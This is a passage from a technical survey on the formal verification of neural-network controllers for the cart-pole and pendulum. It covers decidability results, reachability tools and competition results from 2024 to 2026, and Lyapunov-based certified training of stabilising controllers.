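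*Verisig* (2018) shows that reachability is decidable for neural networks with one hidden layer, meaning that some algorithm always answers the reachability question correctly. For more layers, its proof relies on Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials. The conjecture matters for smooth units such as tanh, which are built from exponentials. Decidability for ReLU networks does not depend on it, because a computer can in principle check every on-off pattern of the units.

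### What complexity theory says about closed loops

With no limit on time, no algorithm can determine, for every closed loop with a ReLU network, whether the state ever enters a given set. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that this problem is undecidable even if the plant only stores the network's output as the next state. It remains undecidable for loops with a single starting state and a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights.

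In their proof, Schilling and Zimmermann make the closed loop simulate a two-counter machine, a simple program that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it eventually stops. The three state variables store the current line and the two counters, and the network carries out one instruction each time the controller acts. The state reaches the target if and only if the program stops, so an algorithm that could always decide whether the closed loop reaches its target could also decide whether any two-counter machine stops, which is impossible.

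The competition's cart-pole runs for only ten seconds, so this theorem does not apply to it. The proof also needs counters that can grow without limit, which a pole and cart that stay within bounds can't provide. For a class that includes plants with several linear modes, Schilling and Zimmermann show that an algorithm can decide whether a property holds over any fixed number of steps. By checking one more step at a time, it will eventually find any violation that exists, but it may run forever if there is none. The cart-pole's full equations contain sines and cosines, so they fall outside the linear cases, and a general method can't assume that a nonlinear plant is any easier to verify. Schilling and Zimmermann note that verification over unlimited time is undecidable for sufficiently complex plants, even without a controller.

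Stability has a similar limit. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proves that no algorithm can determine, for every linear plant with a ReLU network, whether all trajectories from all possible states converge to the equilibrium in a stable way. He starts from an earlier undecidability result for systems whose variables cannot go beyond −1 or 1. ReLU units can reproduce that restriction exactly:

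sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

where sat(x) equals x between −1 and 1 and stays constant outside that range. One consequence concerns methods that search for a polynomial Lyapunov function and try higher degrees whenever they fail. No general formula can use the plant and the network to calculate a degree at which it is safe to give up.

No controller can make every state of the linearised cart-pole converge when acceleration is limited, because states with |z| above a_max/g cannot be recovered. The useful question is therefore whether the controller makes every state in a bounded starting set converge. Korda shows that if the closed loop has a sufficiently smooth Lyapunov function that meets certain quadratic bounds, it also has a polynomial one on any closed and bounded region. A search can then find a proof in principle, although the polynomial may be too large to compute.

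## How far have proofs over a fixed time horizon got?

The best result in the competition is a proof over a ten-second horizon for part of the cart-pole's initial set. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified the property in 2025 and 2026 after its developers cut every starting range to 40% of its width. No tool has proved the property for the full set, and none has reported a counterexample.

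Researchers first analysed a network's decisions exactly, one at a time. They then extended exact analysis to a few dozen steps of the closed loop, and used approximate analysis for longer horizons.

### Four questions about a single push

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) encoded a cart-pole network whose controller applies the push with the higher estimated value. They used a solver to search a given box of states for one where the estimate for "right" does not exceed the estimate for "left" by a required margin. The encoding is exact, so if no such state exists, the margin holds throughout the box. They allowed a total error of up to 10⁻⁶ in the constraints between layers so that rounding would not hide a real solution.

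They asked four such questions:

| | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole's lean | Pole's angular velocity | Margin | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5° right | 0 | 100 | yes |
| 2 | within ±0.5 | within ±0.2 | 4° to 5° right | within ±0.1 | 100 | yes |
| 3 | −2 or further left | within ±0.2 | 1.5° to 2° right | within ±0.25 | 10 | yes |
| 4 | −2 or further left | within ±0.4 | 2° right to 1° left | 0 to 0.1, turning left | 10 | no |

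The solver took at most a few hundredths of a second for each question. For the fourth, it found a state in which the cart is two metres left of centre and moving left at 0.4 metres per second. The pole leans 0.15° to the right and is turning left. Lomuscio and Maganti report that the network pushes left in this state. They call this a bug because the cart is near the left end of the track and the pole leans right.

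But the push may be correct. A push to the left tips the pole to the right, and the cart can only move back towards the centre by following a pole that leans right. The pole is also already turning left. If its angular velocity of 0.1 is in radians per second, it will be leaning left within 0.03 seconds, and catching it will then take a push to the left. The controller may still balance the pole from the state the solver found, even though that state breaks Lomuscio and Maganti's rule.

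A "yes" to the other questions does not show that the controller can balance the pole either. A controller that always pushed towards the lean would pass the first three and still drop the pole. Each time the pole swung through vertical, the controller would keep pushing in the previous direction until the next reading. This would speed the pole up, so the swings would grow until the pole passed its limit. The queries cannot detect this because they contain no equations of motion.

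### Unrolling the closed loop

Bounded model checking adds the plant. It writes out the closed loop for a fixed number of steps K and asks whether any starting state leads to a forbidden one:

x₀ ∈ I, x₁ = E(x₀, f(x₀)), …, x_K = E(x_(K−1), f(x_(K−1))), x_K ∈ U

Here, I is the initial set, U is the set of forbidden states, f is the network, and E is the plant's rule for one step. If no x₀ meets all these conditions for K or any smaller number of steps, the bounded-state property holds for K steps.

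Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, did this for an inverted pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The angle and angular velocity start between −0.35 and 0.35 and must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Their model of the pendulum is affine, so the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the motor's command, plus a constant. They also replaced the network's tanh units with "hard tanh", which returns its input unchanged between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. With both simplifications, the whole loop follows a single linear formula in each region of the state space.

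Their method divides the state space into polygons, one for each linear formula. At each step it cuts the current set of states along the polygons' edges and moves the corners of each piece according to that piece's formula. The moved corners span the new piece. Together, the new pieces form the exact reachable set, and the next step starts from it.

At step 51, after about 30 minutes of computing, the method found a trajectory that leaves the permitted range. The sets are exact, so the violation is real in this model. It does not prove that the original controller fails, because tanh and hard tanh differ by up to 0.24.

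For comparison, Sotoudeh and Thakur ran ReluPlex, a solver for ReLU networks, on the same problem, and it completed two steps in an hour. Each number of steps needed a separate query, and ReluPlex could not reuse work from earlier queries. A query about K steps contains K copies of the network, so checking every length up to 51 would involve 1,326 copies in total.

Exact analysis takes more computation as K grows, even when a method reuses its work. With n ReLU units, K decisions allow up to 2^(nK) on-off patterns. Most of these patterns never occur, which is why 51 steps were possible, but each new step can cut the existing pieces again. Also in one hour, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method completed 25 steps for a simplified quadcopter and 13 for a satellite. All three plants have two state variables, and their implementation handles only two-dimensional sets. The cart-pole would need four-dimensional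 pieces, which have more corners and are harder to cut.

Chang and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed to analyse each decision by networks that choose from a fixed list of actions, as in CartPole-v1. They noted that such choices tend to amplify the errors of reachability analysis. Their algorithm rewrites the network as an exactly equivalent decision tree. Each branching point tests whether one unit is on or which of two outputs is larger, and each end point gives an action. The algorithm leaves out branches that no state can reach, so the tree's size grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer.

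Verification with the tree ran up to twice as fast for CartPole-v1 and up to 21 times as fast for MountainCar-v0, in which a car has to rock its way up a hill. But a tree simplifies only the controller, so the tool still has to compute the plant's motion between decisions.

### Enclosing one control period

The competition's tools reduce computation by over-approximating sets instead of computing them exactly. Their accuracy depends on how they handle each control period, because the cart-pole problem has 500 of them.

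The number z = θ + θ̇/λ from the previous section makes a good example. It combines the pole's lean and angular velocity, and without control it grows by a factor of 1.115 between readings. At the start it lies between −0.109 and 0.109. One control period then goes as follows:

1. Write the current set using factors that range from −1 to 1. Here z = 0.109p, where each value of the factor p stands for one possible value of z.
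2. Enclose the network's output as a function of the same factors. Say the tool can show that the commanded acceleration always lies within 0.1 m/s² of 17z. It then writes the acceleration as 17z + 0.1q₁, where a new factor q₁ covers everything the straight line misses.
3. Enclose the plant's motion for 0.02 seconds at that acceleration. In this example, z⁺ = 1.115z − 0.0117 × acceleration, where z⁺ is the value at the next reading.
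4. Substitute the acceleration from step 2, which gives z⁺ ≈ 0.915z − 0.0012q₁, or 0.0997p − 0.0012q₁.
5. Compare the result with the specification, and use it as the starting set for the next period.

The half-width of z falls from 0.109 to 0.101 because the same p appears in both the state and the command, so most of the growth cancels. With interval arithmetic, it rose.

In a full cart-pole model, step 3 takes more work because the equations contain sines and cosines. The tools expand the motion as a polynomial in time and compute a guaranteed bound on the error. They must also enclose the state at every moment between readings, because the competition's formula applies continuously from 8 to 10 seconds.

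Each period adds at least one new factor. After two periods, z is about 0.0913p − 0.0011q₁ − 0.0012q₂, and after 500 it has 501 terms. A network with many units that could be on or off adds many more terms. The tools therefore occasionally merge small terms, which brings back some of the wrapping excess.

The network's enclosure must also tighten as the proof proceeds. If the error stayed at 0.1 m/s², the half-width of z would level off at about 0.014, more than ten times what the target allows. If the first sets are too wide, the errors stay large and the process may never start to converge.

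### How CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach differ

All three tools follow this cycle, but they describe the sets differently. The sum of factors in the example is a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of all points given by a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow powers and products of the factors. For example, a polynomial zonotope can represent the curve of points (p, p²) itself, while the smallest ordinary zonotope around that curve is a full rectangle. Polynomial zonotopes can therefore follow reachable sets that bend, and they let CORA enclose a unit's output with a curve instead of a straight line. Sasaki and colleagues note that many operations on these sets take only polynomial time, and that CORA can automatically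 refine its enclosures of individual units.

CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the state. It uses the CROWN method, which first bounds each ReLU unit between two lines. If a unit's input s lies between −1 and 3, its output is at most 0.75s + 0.75 and at least αs for any α from 0 to 1. CROWN then works backwards from the network's output to its inputs, choosing the upper or lower line for each unit according to the sign of the weight that follows. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α to tighten the bounds.

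CROWN-Reach uses Taylor models for the plant. It inserts the network's linear bounds into the Taylor models' polynomials, so the command remains a function of the state. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the initial set and processes the pieces in parallel.

JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but switches to zonotopes for the network. For the ReLU unit above, a zonotope gives 0.75s + 0.375 + 0.375q, a band with parallel edges and one new factor q. The tool must convert between the two kinds of set in every control period, and each conversion can lose dependencies.

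Its developers can set the order of the polynomials in time and in the starting state. In 2026, wherever they listed the order in the starting state, it was 1, so the polynomials were linear in that state and the error interval had to cover any curvature. This keeps each run fast but makes splitting more important.

Each tool also looks for violations. CORA first simulates random runs and tries to prove the property only if none of them violates it. CROWN-Reach also samples starting states, while JuliaReach rigorously encloses the trajectory from a chosen starting point.

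### Cart-pole results from 2024 to 2026

The competition introduced the cart-pole in 2024 and has not changed it since. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported the results for 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues those for 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues those for 2026:

| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified for a smaller set of unstated size, 26 s | verified for 40% of each radius, 241 s | verified for 40% of each radius, 227 s |
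| CROWN-Reach | unknown, 6.2 s | unknown, 6.4 s | unknown, 6.5 s |
| JuliaReach | no result listed | no result listed | no result listed |
| NNV | unknown | unknown | did not take part |
| immrax | did not take part | no result listed | no result listed |

GoTube, which took part only in 2024, passed the full initial set, but its method gives 90% statistical confidence instead of a proof.

The two later reports list CROWN-Reach's result under "Balancing" instead of "CartPole". This is almost certainly the same problem, because the competition has no other benchmark by that name and the verdict and running time hardly changed. NNV's 2025 table has no cart-pole row, but according to the text, every benchmark missing from the table came out as "unknown" because the method's bounds were too loose.

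A radius here is half the width of a starting range. At 40% of the original radii, the cart starts within 4 centimetres of the centre, the pole starts within 0.04 radians (2.3°) of vertical, and both velocities start within ±0.02. Because all four ranges shrink, the box has only 0.4⁴, or 2.56%, of the original volume. CORA's results table still marks the benchmark as verified, with an asterisk, so anyone who counts the verified rows without checking the text will overstate the result.

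CORA's time rose from 26 seconds in 2024 to 241 seconds in 2025, probably because the set was much smaller in 2024. The plot for that year covers only about two centimetres of cart position and 0.01 radians of lean. From 2025 to 2026 the set stayed the same and the time fell by 6%.

The 2026 plot is also relevant to the limits that the competition's formula omits. The reachable set appears to stay between about −0.15 and 0.1 metres in position and within about 0.05 radians in angle. If so, the same computation proves that the cart never comes near the ends of its one-metre rail, at least from the smaller set of starting states.

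A smaller box helps partly because it shrinks the errors in enclosing the network and the plant. At 40% of the radius, the error is about 16% as large for a smooth curve and about 40% as large for a ReLU unit that could be on or off.

The second is that the tool's set can grow more before it includes unrecoverable states. The largest value of z is 0.044 in the smaller box and 0.109 in the full one. If the network's output stays between −1 and 1, the pole cannot be recovered once z exceeds 0.204. Even at the uncontrolled growth rate, the smaller set would take about 14 readings to reach that limit, compared with about six for the full set.

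Small boxes could in principle cover the full set. Dividing each range into three gives 81 boxes, each slightly smaller than the one CORA verified. At 227 seconds per box, running all of them would take about five hours, which is not an extreme amount of computing. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor benchmark into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes to process them, with many running in parallel.

However, the estimate assumes that every box is as easy to verify as the central one. Boxes near the edge of the initial set are equally narrow, but their trajectories start further from equilibrium, where the pole is closer to being unrecoverable and the network may behave less regularly. The reports do not mention anyone trying this approach, but any boxes that failed would at least show which starting states cause the difficulty.

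Competition entrants commonly shrink the initial set. JuliaReach's developers could verify the quadrotor only after cutting its six uncertain starting ranges to 1% of their width. For the spacecraft docking benchmark, they halved the two velocity ranges.

### Does the control frequency explain the difference?

The single pendulum shows how quickly the same tools can finish an easier problem. In 2026, CROWN-Reach verified it in 0.6 seconds, and CORA and JuliaReach in 4.1 seconds each, over the full initial set. (immrax reached the opposite verdict, but for a controller that responds continuously.)

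The other benchmarks allow a partial check of Sasaki and colleagues' suggestion that frequent control steps make the cart-pole hard to verify:

| Benchmark | State variables | Readings | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | three tools verified it in 0.6 to 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | CROWN-Reach 67 s, JuliaReach 825 s, CORA unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown for CORA and JuliaReach |
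| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | three tools verified it in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s, JuliaReach unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | CORA verified a smaller set, CROWN-Reach unknown |

CORA took 56 times as long on the cart-pole as on the pendulum, mostly because the cart-pole run had 25 times as many readings. The time per reading also rose, from about 0.2 seconds to 0.45.

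The evidence that frequent readings cause the "unknown" verdicts is weaker. No benchmark has between 50 and 500 readings, and the cart-pole is the only one at the high end. The cart-pole is also strongly unstable and has a target a hundredth as wide as its starting range, and either of these could cause the verdicts instead. The quadrotor has three times as many state variables, but its altitude range only has to shrink from 0.8 to 0.12, a factor of less than seven.

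Difficulty also varies among benchmarks with the same number of readings. The single and double pendulums both have 20, yet JuliaReach took about 200 times as long on the double pendulum. Spacecraft docking has only 40 and remains open, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear safety condition. One version of the double pendulum reads the state every 0.02 seconds, as the cart-pole does, but its controller violates the specification. A single bad trajectory was enough to show this, so no tool had to keep its enclosures tight.

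CORA's result is the strongest evidence that frequent readings alone do not make a tool fail. CORA followed the smaller initial set through all 500 readings and ended inside the target. The full set had the same number of readings, so the width of the initial set must matter too. Both could contribute, since a wide set produces larger errors and frequent readings cause errors to be added more often.

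CROWN-Reach may have stopped well before the end of the run, perhaps because its set had already grown too large. It ran for only 6.5 seconds, whereas 500 readings would take 16 seconds at its pendulum rate of about 0.03 seconds per reading. The time per reading differs between plants, though, and Sasaki and colleagues do not report where the computation stopped.

Simple experiments could separate the possible causes. The developers could keep the network and the 0.02-second interval but change the horizon, widen the target or try a series of larger initial sets. In each run, they would record the reading at which the computed set starts to grow. Growth within the first dozen readings would point to the instability and the width of the initial set. Slow growth over hundreds of readings would support the organisers' explanation. A set that stayed small but missed the target would point to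 the tolerance.

Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verdicts in 2026 as in 2025. Computation times stayed broadly the same for every tool except JuliaReach, whose times fell from 11 to 4 seconds for the single pendulum and from 40 to 14 minutes for the double pendulum after its developers reorganised the code for Taylor models. All tools run on the same server, but their developers choose the settings for each benchmark beforehand, and the published times exclude that work. In 2024 the organisers said they would like to add a comparison on unseen problems without such tuning.

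### Other work from 2026

Outside the competition, researchers have often tested new methods on its other benchmarks. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) covers three of them: the TORA cart, the unicycle and a rigid body whose orientation the network controls. For each plant, the paper trains networks with half, the same and twice the number of units in the competition's controller. This tests how a method copes with larger networks, whereas the cart-pole seems to be difficult more because a small network interacts repeatedly with an unstable plant.

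In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared their branch-and-bound verifier with other tools on nine benchmarks from the 2025 competition, including the single pendulum. They replaced each plant's continuous motion with forward Euler steps, so their proofs do not automatically apply to the continuous plants.

*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (October 2026) does not use a fixed time horizon. It trains 20 controllers for Gymnasium's cart-pole and 20 for its pendulum, and searches for a forward-invariant set for each. A state that starts inside such a set never leaves it, so a successful proof covers all future time without stepping through the control loop hundreds of times.

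## Can stabilisation be proved for all time?

Researchers have proved that certain neural networks bring the cart-pole to rest from every state in a stated region, with no time limit. Verifying one of these networks took 2.7 seconds. The proofs use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls at every step until the pole is upright and still, so a tool only has to examine one step from each state. The function must be found first, and in all the neural-network results below, researchers trained it together with the controller. This is easier than the competition's task, where the network is fixed in advance.

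### Stability and attraction

"The state converges to upright" describes asymptotic stability, which combines two properties. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a state starting within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. The equilibrium is attractive if every state starting within some distance of it converges to it.

Neither stability nor attractivity implies the other. If a controller balances the pole but ignores the cart's position, a cart that starts at rest one millimetre off centre stays there, so the equilibrium is stable but not attractive. Another controller might catch poles that come up from the right but let any pole leaning left, however slightly, fall and swing all the way round. Its equilibrium is attractive, because every start ends upright, but not stable, because some starts arbitrarily close to upright pass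 through the hanging position first.

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states that converge to the equilibrium. Its exact shape is usually unknown, and a proof identifies a set inside it.

### The Lyapunov conditions

Write one step of the closed loop as x⁺ = F(x), where x is the state at one reading, x⁺ is the state at the next, and x = 0 is the upright equilibrium. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a box B of states if

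- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in B, and
- V(F(x)) < V(x) for every other x in B.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the Lyapunov function V to an energy that keeps decreasing in the closed-loop system.

To get from these conditions to convergence, we choose a number c small enough that the sublevel set {V ≤ c}, which contains every state with V at most c, lies entirely inside B. From any state in this set, the next state has a lower V, so it is also in the set. Because the set lies inside B, the conditions apply again at each step, and the state never leaves the set.

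V decreases but can't fall below zero, so it converges to some limit a ≥ 0. If a were positive, the state would always stay in the region where V is between a and c. This region excludes the equilibrium, so if V and F are continuous, V drops by at least some fixed amount at each step there and would eventually fall below a, which is a contradiction. So V tends to zero and the state tends to the equilibrium. The equilibrium is also stable, because small sublevel sets fit tightly around it and the state cannot leave them.

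The set {V ≤ c} has to lie inside the box B because V may fall at a step that carries the state out of B, where nobody has checked the conditions. When V is a neural network, {V ≤ c} may also have a separate piece outside B, and the state could jump there in one step. Shi and colleagues rule out leaving B by also checking that x⁺ is in B. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, surround B with a larger box that holds everything the loop can reach from B in one step. They compute the smallest value of V between the two boxes and choose c below it. A state that starts in B with V ≤ c then cannot land between the boxes, because V would have to rise.

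### A pendulum worked through

Take the competition's single pendulum, θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T, and replace its continuous motion with forward Euler steps of 0.05 seconds. Write ω for the angular velocity and let the controller be T = −0.75θ − 0.5ω. One step is then

θ⁺ = θ + 0.05ω

ω⁺ = ω + 0.05(2 sin θ − 6θ − 4ω)

One candidate is V = 8θ² + 2θω + ω². It equals 7θ² + (θ + ω)², so it is zero only when the rod is upright and at rest.

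The middle term, 2θω, is needed because V can rise without it. Suppose the rod starts at rest with a lean of 0.5 radians, so V = 2. After one step the rod has begun to turn back, with ω = −0.102, but its lean is still 0.5, and V falls to 1.908. Without the middle term, V would rise to 2.010, because the rod has gained speed but not yet moved.

For small leans sin θ is close to θ. With that replacement, multiplying out gives

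V(x⁺) − V(x) = −0.36θ² + 0.06θω − 0.26ω² = −[0.33θ² + 0.23ω² + 0.03(θ − ω)²]

Every term in the bracket is a square with a positive coefficient, so V falls from every state except the equilibrium. The true value of sin θ is slightly smaller than θ. For leans up to 1 radian, this makes the θ² coefficient more negative and lowers the θω coefficient from 0.06, but not below 0.03, so V still falls by at least 0.33θ² + 0.23ω².

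Now suppose the motor's torque cannot exceed 1.75, which is just enough for every command in the box |θ| ≤ 1, |ω| ≤ 2. Outside the box, the controller may command more torque than the motor can supply, so the calculation no longer applies. The largest sublevel set inside the box is {V ≤ 3.5}, an ellipse that reaches 0.71 radians and 2 radians per second and covers just over half the box. Every trajectory that starts in the ellipse converges. From the corner θ = 1, ω = 2, V falls from 16 to 14.6 in the first step, but θ grows to 1.1, which is outside the box, so the proof does not cover the steps that follow.

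The same numbers also give a time limit for stabilisation. V falls by at least 3.6% per step, so from anywhere in the ellipse the lean is below 0.001 radians after at most about 18 seconds. The actual loop is much faster, since the lean eventually shrinks by about 10% per step near upright. A Lyapunov proof can therefore establish a time limit, but that limit may be far too late to be useful.

### Learning the controller and the function together

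A neural network is too complex to multiply out by hand, and a good V is hard to guess. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train both the controller and V in three phases. They first train the controller to copy a linear quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller computed from the linearised plant. They then train V to decrease under that controller, and finally train the two networks together.

The training loss at a state x is max(0, V(F(x)) − V(x) + δ), which is zero once V falls by at least the margin δ. Random states rarely hit the few places where V still rises, so counterexample-guided training searches for them. The search starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that most increases V(F(x)) − V(x), while keeping it inside the training region. States where V rises go into the training data. After each round of training, a formal verifier checks the whole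 box, and any counterexamples it finds also go into the data.

A network for V can satisfy the first two conditions by construction, which leaves only the third to learn and verify. In one of Ledesma Martin and Pauli's designs,

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance and G is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between 0.5 and 2. V then always lies between 0.125‖x‖² and 2‖x‖², so it cannot be zero away from the equilibrium.

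On a pendulum with both variables between −12 and 12, this design gave a region with an average area of 132 (in radians times radians per second), against 60 for a quadratic V. Ledesma Martin and Pauli then extended the checked box outwards ring by ring, without retraining, which raised the averages to 821 for this design and 324 for the quadratic V. For a vehicle following a circular path, however, the less flexible quadratic V had the larger region after the extension, 56 against 24.

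### How a verifier completes the proof

When the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier still has to check the whole box. Researchers use four main methods.

The pendulum calculation above is a small sum-of-squares proof. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can never be negative, and optimisation programs can search for such a form. But the method needs polynomials, and Shi and colleagues note that classical methods of this kind are often limited to linear or polynomial controllers.

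An SMT solver checks, as a logic problem, whether any state in the box breaks a Lyapunov condition. If it proves that none does, the condition holds throughout the box. Many papers use the solver dReal because it accepts sines and exponentials, but it runs only on CPUs and slows down sharply as the network and the number of state dimensions grow.

Mixed-integer programming encodes the ReLU units exactly, as in Lomuscio and Maganti's checks of single pushes. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the box into cells, enclose the plant between linear bounds in each cell, and maximise V(x⁺) − V(x) over the cell. A negative maximum proves that V decreases in one step from every state in that cell, but a positive one may give a spurious counterexample.

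Bound propagation computes a linear lower bound on V(x) − V(x⁺) over a given box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate, and if it is positive, V falls everywhere in that box. If not, branch-and-bound splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this for tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The user writes the plant, the controller and V as one program, and can usually check a different property by changing a few lines.

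### Certified training

Counterexample-guided training makes V fall at individual states, but the verifier needs bounds that hold over whole boxes of states, and those can remain loose even when no counterexample exists. Shi and colleagues train on the bounds. For each small box in the training data, their program computes a guaranteed upper limit on how badly any state in the box could break the conditions, then adjusts both networks to lower that limit. It splits each box that remains unproved along the variable whose split reduces the loss most.

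For the cart-pole, training began with 12,480 boxes and ended 49 minutes later with 3.8 million, of which 99.95% needed no further splitting. α,β-CROWN then completed the proof in 68 seconds when it started from the whole box, and in 2.7 seconds when it started from the boxes made during training. The controller has a single hidden layer of eight ReLU units, and V is quadratic.

The table gives the shorter times. The earlier pendulum results come from Yang and colleagues (2024), and the earlier cart-pole result comes from Wu and colleagues (2023). Both groups' methods used counterexamples.

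| Plant | Input limit | Box | Earlier region and time | Region in Shi and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 8.15 mgL | θ and θ̇ within ±12 | 239 in 33 s | 505 | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 1.02 mgL | θ and θ̇ within ±12 | 187 in 25 s | 458 | 2.2 s |
| Cart-pole | 30 N | all four variables within ±1 | 0.037 in 2.2 min | 1.35 | 2.7 s |

Here mgL is the largest torque that gravity can exert on the rod. The weak motor can only just lift the rod from horizontal, while the strong one can overcome gravity at any angle. The pendulum's box has an area of 576, so the verified regions fill 88% and 79% of it. The cart-pole's region fills only 8% of its box, which has a volume of 16.

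All three plant models use Euler steps of 0.05 seconds, which are coarse for some of these states. A rod turning at 12 radians per second covers 34° in one step. Without control, a small lean of the cart-pole's pole grows by about 16% per step in the Euler model and by nearly 18% over the same interval in continuous time. A controller with some margin would probably tolerate that difference, but the proof does not cover it.

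The verified region has more than 3,000 times the volume of the initial set in the competition's cart-pole, but this comparison also needs care because Shi and colleagues' cart is stronger and can recover from much larger leans. A force of 30 newtons accelerates their one-kilogram cart at 30 metres per second squared, about fifteen times the competition's limit if the competition network's output stays between −1 and 1.

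### Larger regions for the cart-pole

The largest cart-pole region in these papers comes from Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They build on a theorem by Zubov that describes the entire region of attraction through a single function. One version is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt)

where the integral adds up the state's distance from the equilibrium over the whole trajectory that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. A start that converges quickly has a small W. A start that converges slowly has W close to 1, and one that never converges has W equal to 1. The region of attraction is therefore exactly the set where W is below 1.

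A network that learns W also learns where the region ends, so the program can pick training states on both sides of that edge. Random sampling would have put almost every state outside the final cart-pole region, which filled less than 1% of its training box. The box grows during training to include the furthest points that converging trajectories reach.

In five cart-pole runs, Li and colleagues' method produced an average region of 306, and α,β-CROWN verified all five. One verification took 76,443 seconds, or about 21 hours. When they ran Shi and colleagues' method five times on the cart-pole, it succeeded once, with a region of 0.93. Li and colleagues' verification is slow partly because they work in continuous time, where V has to satisfy ∇V · f < 0. This condition contains products of V's slopes and the plant's rates of change, and linear bounds on products are loose. dReal returned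 no answer for the cart-pole, and on the pendulum it took about 25 minutes, compared with four seconds for α,β-CROWN.

When Li and colleagues stopped training after the first stage, before any search for counterexamples, every cart-pole controller passed the simulation test but none passed formal verification. A gradient search found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so this V could not prove convergence. The controllers may still stabilise the cart-pole from those states, since V can rise briefly on a trajectory that converges. When they replaced Zubov sampling with random sampling, no controller passed even the simulation test.

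Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, make verification faster by limiting how steeply V can change. The limit rules out little in principle, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a small positive constant gives another Lyapunov function. They use the limit to derive bounds on the network's curvature, which give much tighter estimates over small boxes. Their proofs also cover disturbances up to a stated size. For the cart-pole, the disturbance is friction between the cart and the track.

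Their check that V falls took between 13 and 78 seconds on a graphics processor for the cart-pole, depending on the number of layers in V. dReal had not finished after four hours. The controller can push the two-kilogram cart with up to 80 newtons. The region covers about 5.4% of a box that extends to 0.9 metres and 0.4 radians.

| Cart-pole result | Plant's motion | Region | Time to verify | Left out near the equilibrium |
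|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Euler steps | 0.037 | 2.2 min | a small neighbourhood |
| Shi and colleagues | Euler steps | 1.35 | 2.7 s | nothing stated |
| Wei and colleagues | continuous, with friction | 0.48 | 13 to 78 s | a ball of radius 0.05 |
| Li and colleagues | continuous | 306 | about 21 h | a small sublevel set |

The volumes of these regions combine metres, radians and their rates per second, so they are hard to picture. A box with all four variables within ±0.54 has a volume of 1.35, and one with all four within ±2.1 has a volume of about 306. The plants also differ, so the table is not a ranking of the methods.

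### The ball around the equilibrium

Most of these proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, because V hardly falls there. In the pendulum example, when the rod is at rest with a lean of 0.001 radians, V falls by only 0.00000036 in one step, and a verifier has to distinguish that decrease from zero despite its own error.

A proof with a gap shows that the state ends up near the equilibrium, but not that it converges. Nor does it show that the state ends up inside the skipped ball, because a state that enters the ball may leave it again. Suppose the pendulum check had skipped a ball of radius 0.05. One step from inside the ball can lead to a state with V just under 0.0195. The check still applies outside the ball, so the state must eventually enter {V ≤ 0.0195} and stay there. That set is a narrow ellipse reaching 0.15 from the equilibrium, three times the ball's radius.

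Wei and colleagues prove a property of this kind, called ultimate boundedness. They could hardly prove more with friction on the track, because a cart that sticks may never come to rest exactly at the centre. But the radius of their ball is 50 times the competition's tolerance of 0.001, so the proof could not establish the competition's target even if the plants were the same.

Li and colleagues exclude a sublevel set {V ≤ c₁}, rather than a ball, from the region where V must fall. They check that V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and a larger value c₂, and that no trajectory leaves the box through its boundary. Every trajectory that starts in {V ≤ c₂} then enters {V ≤ c₁} in finite time and stays there. This set already bounds where the state ends up, so there is no need to enlarge a ball afterwards.

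The code in Li and colleagues' tutorial takes a third approach and allows a small tolerance everywhere. It checks that V(x⁺) is less than 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. When V is far above 10⁻⁵, this guarantees that V shrinks by nearly 10% per step. The guaranteed decrease falls to zero at 10⁻⁵, so V cannot stay above that value in the long run. For the pendulum's V, this corresponds to a lean of 0.0012 radians.

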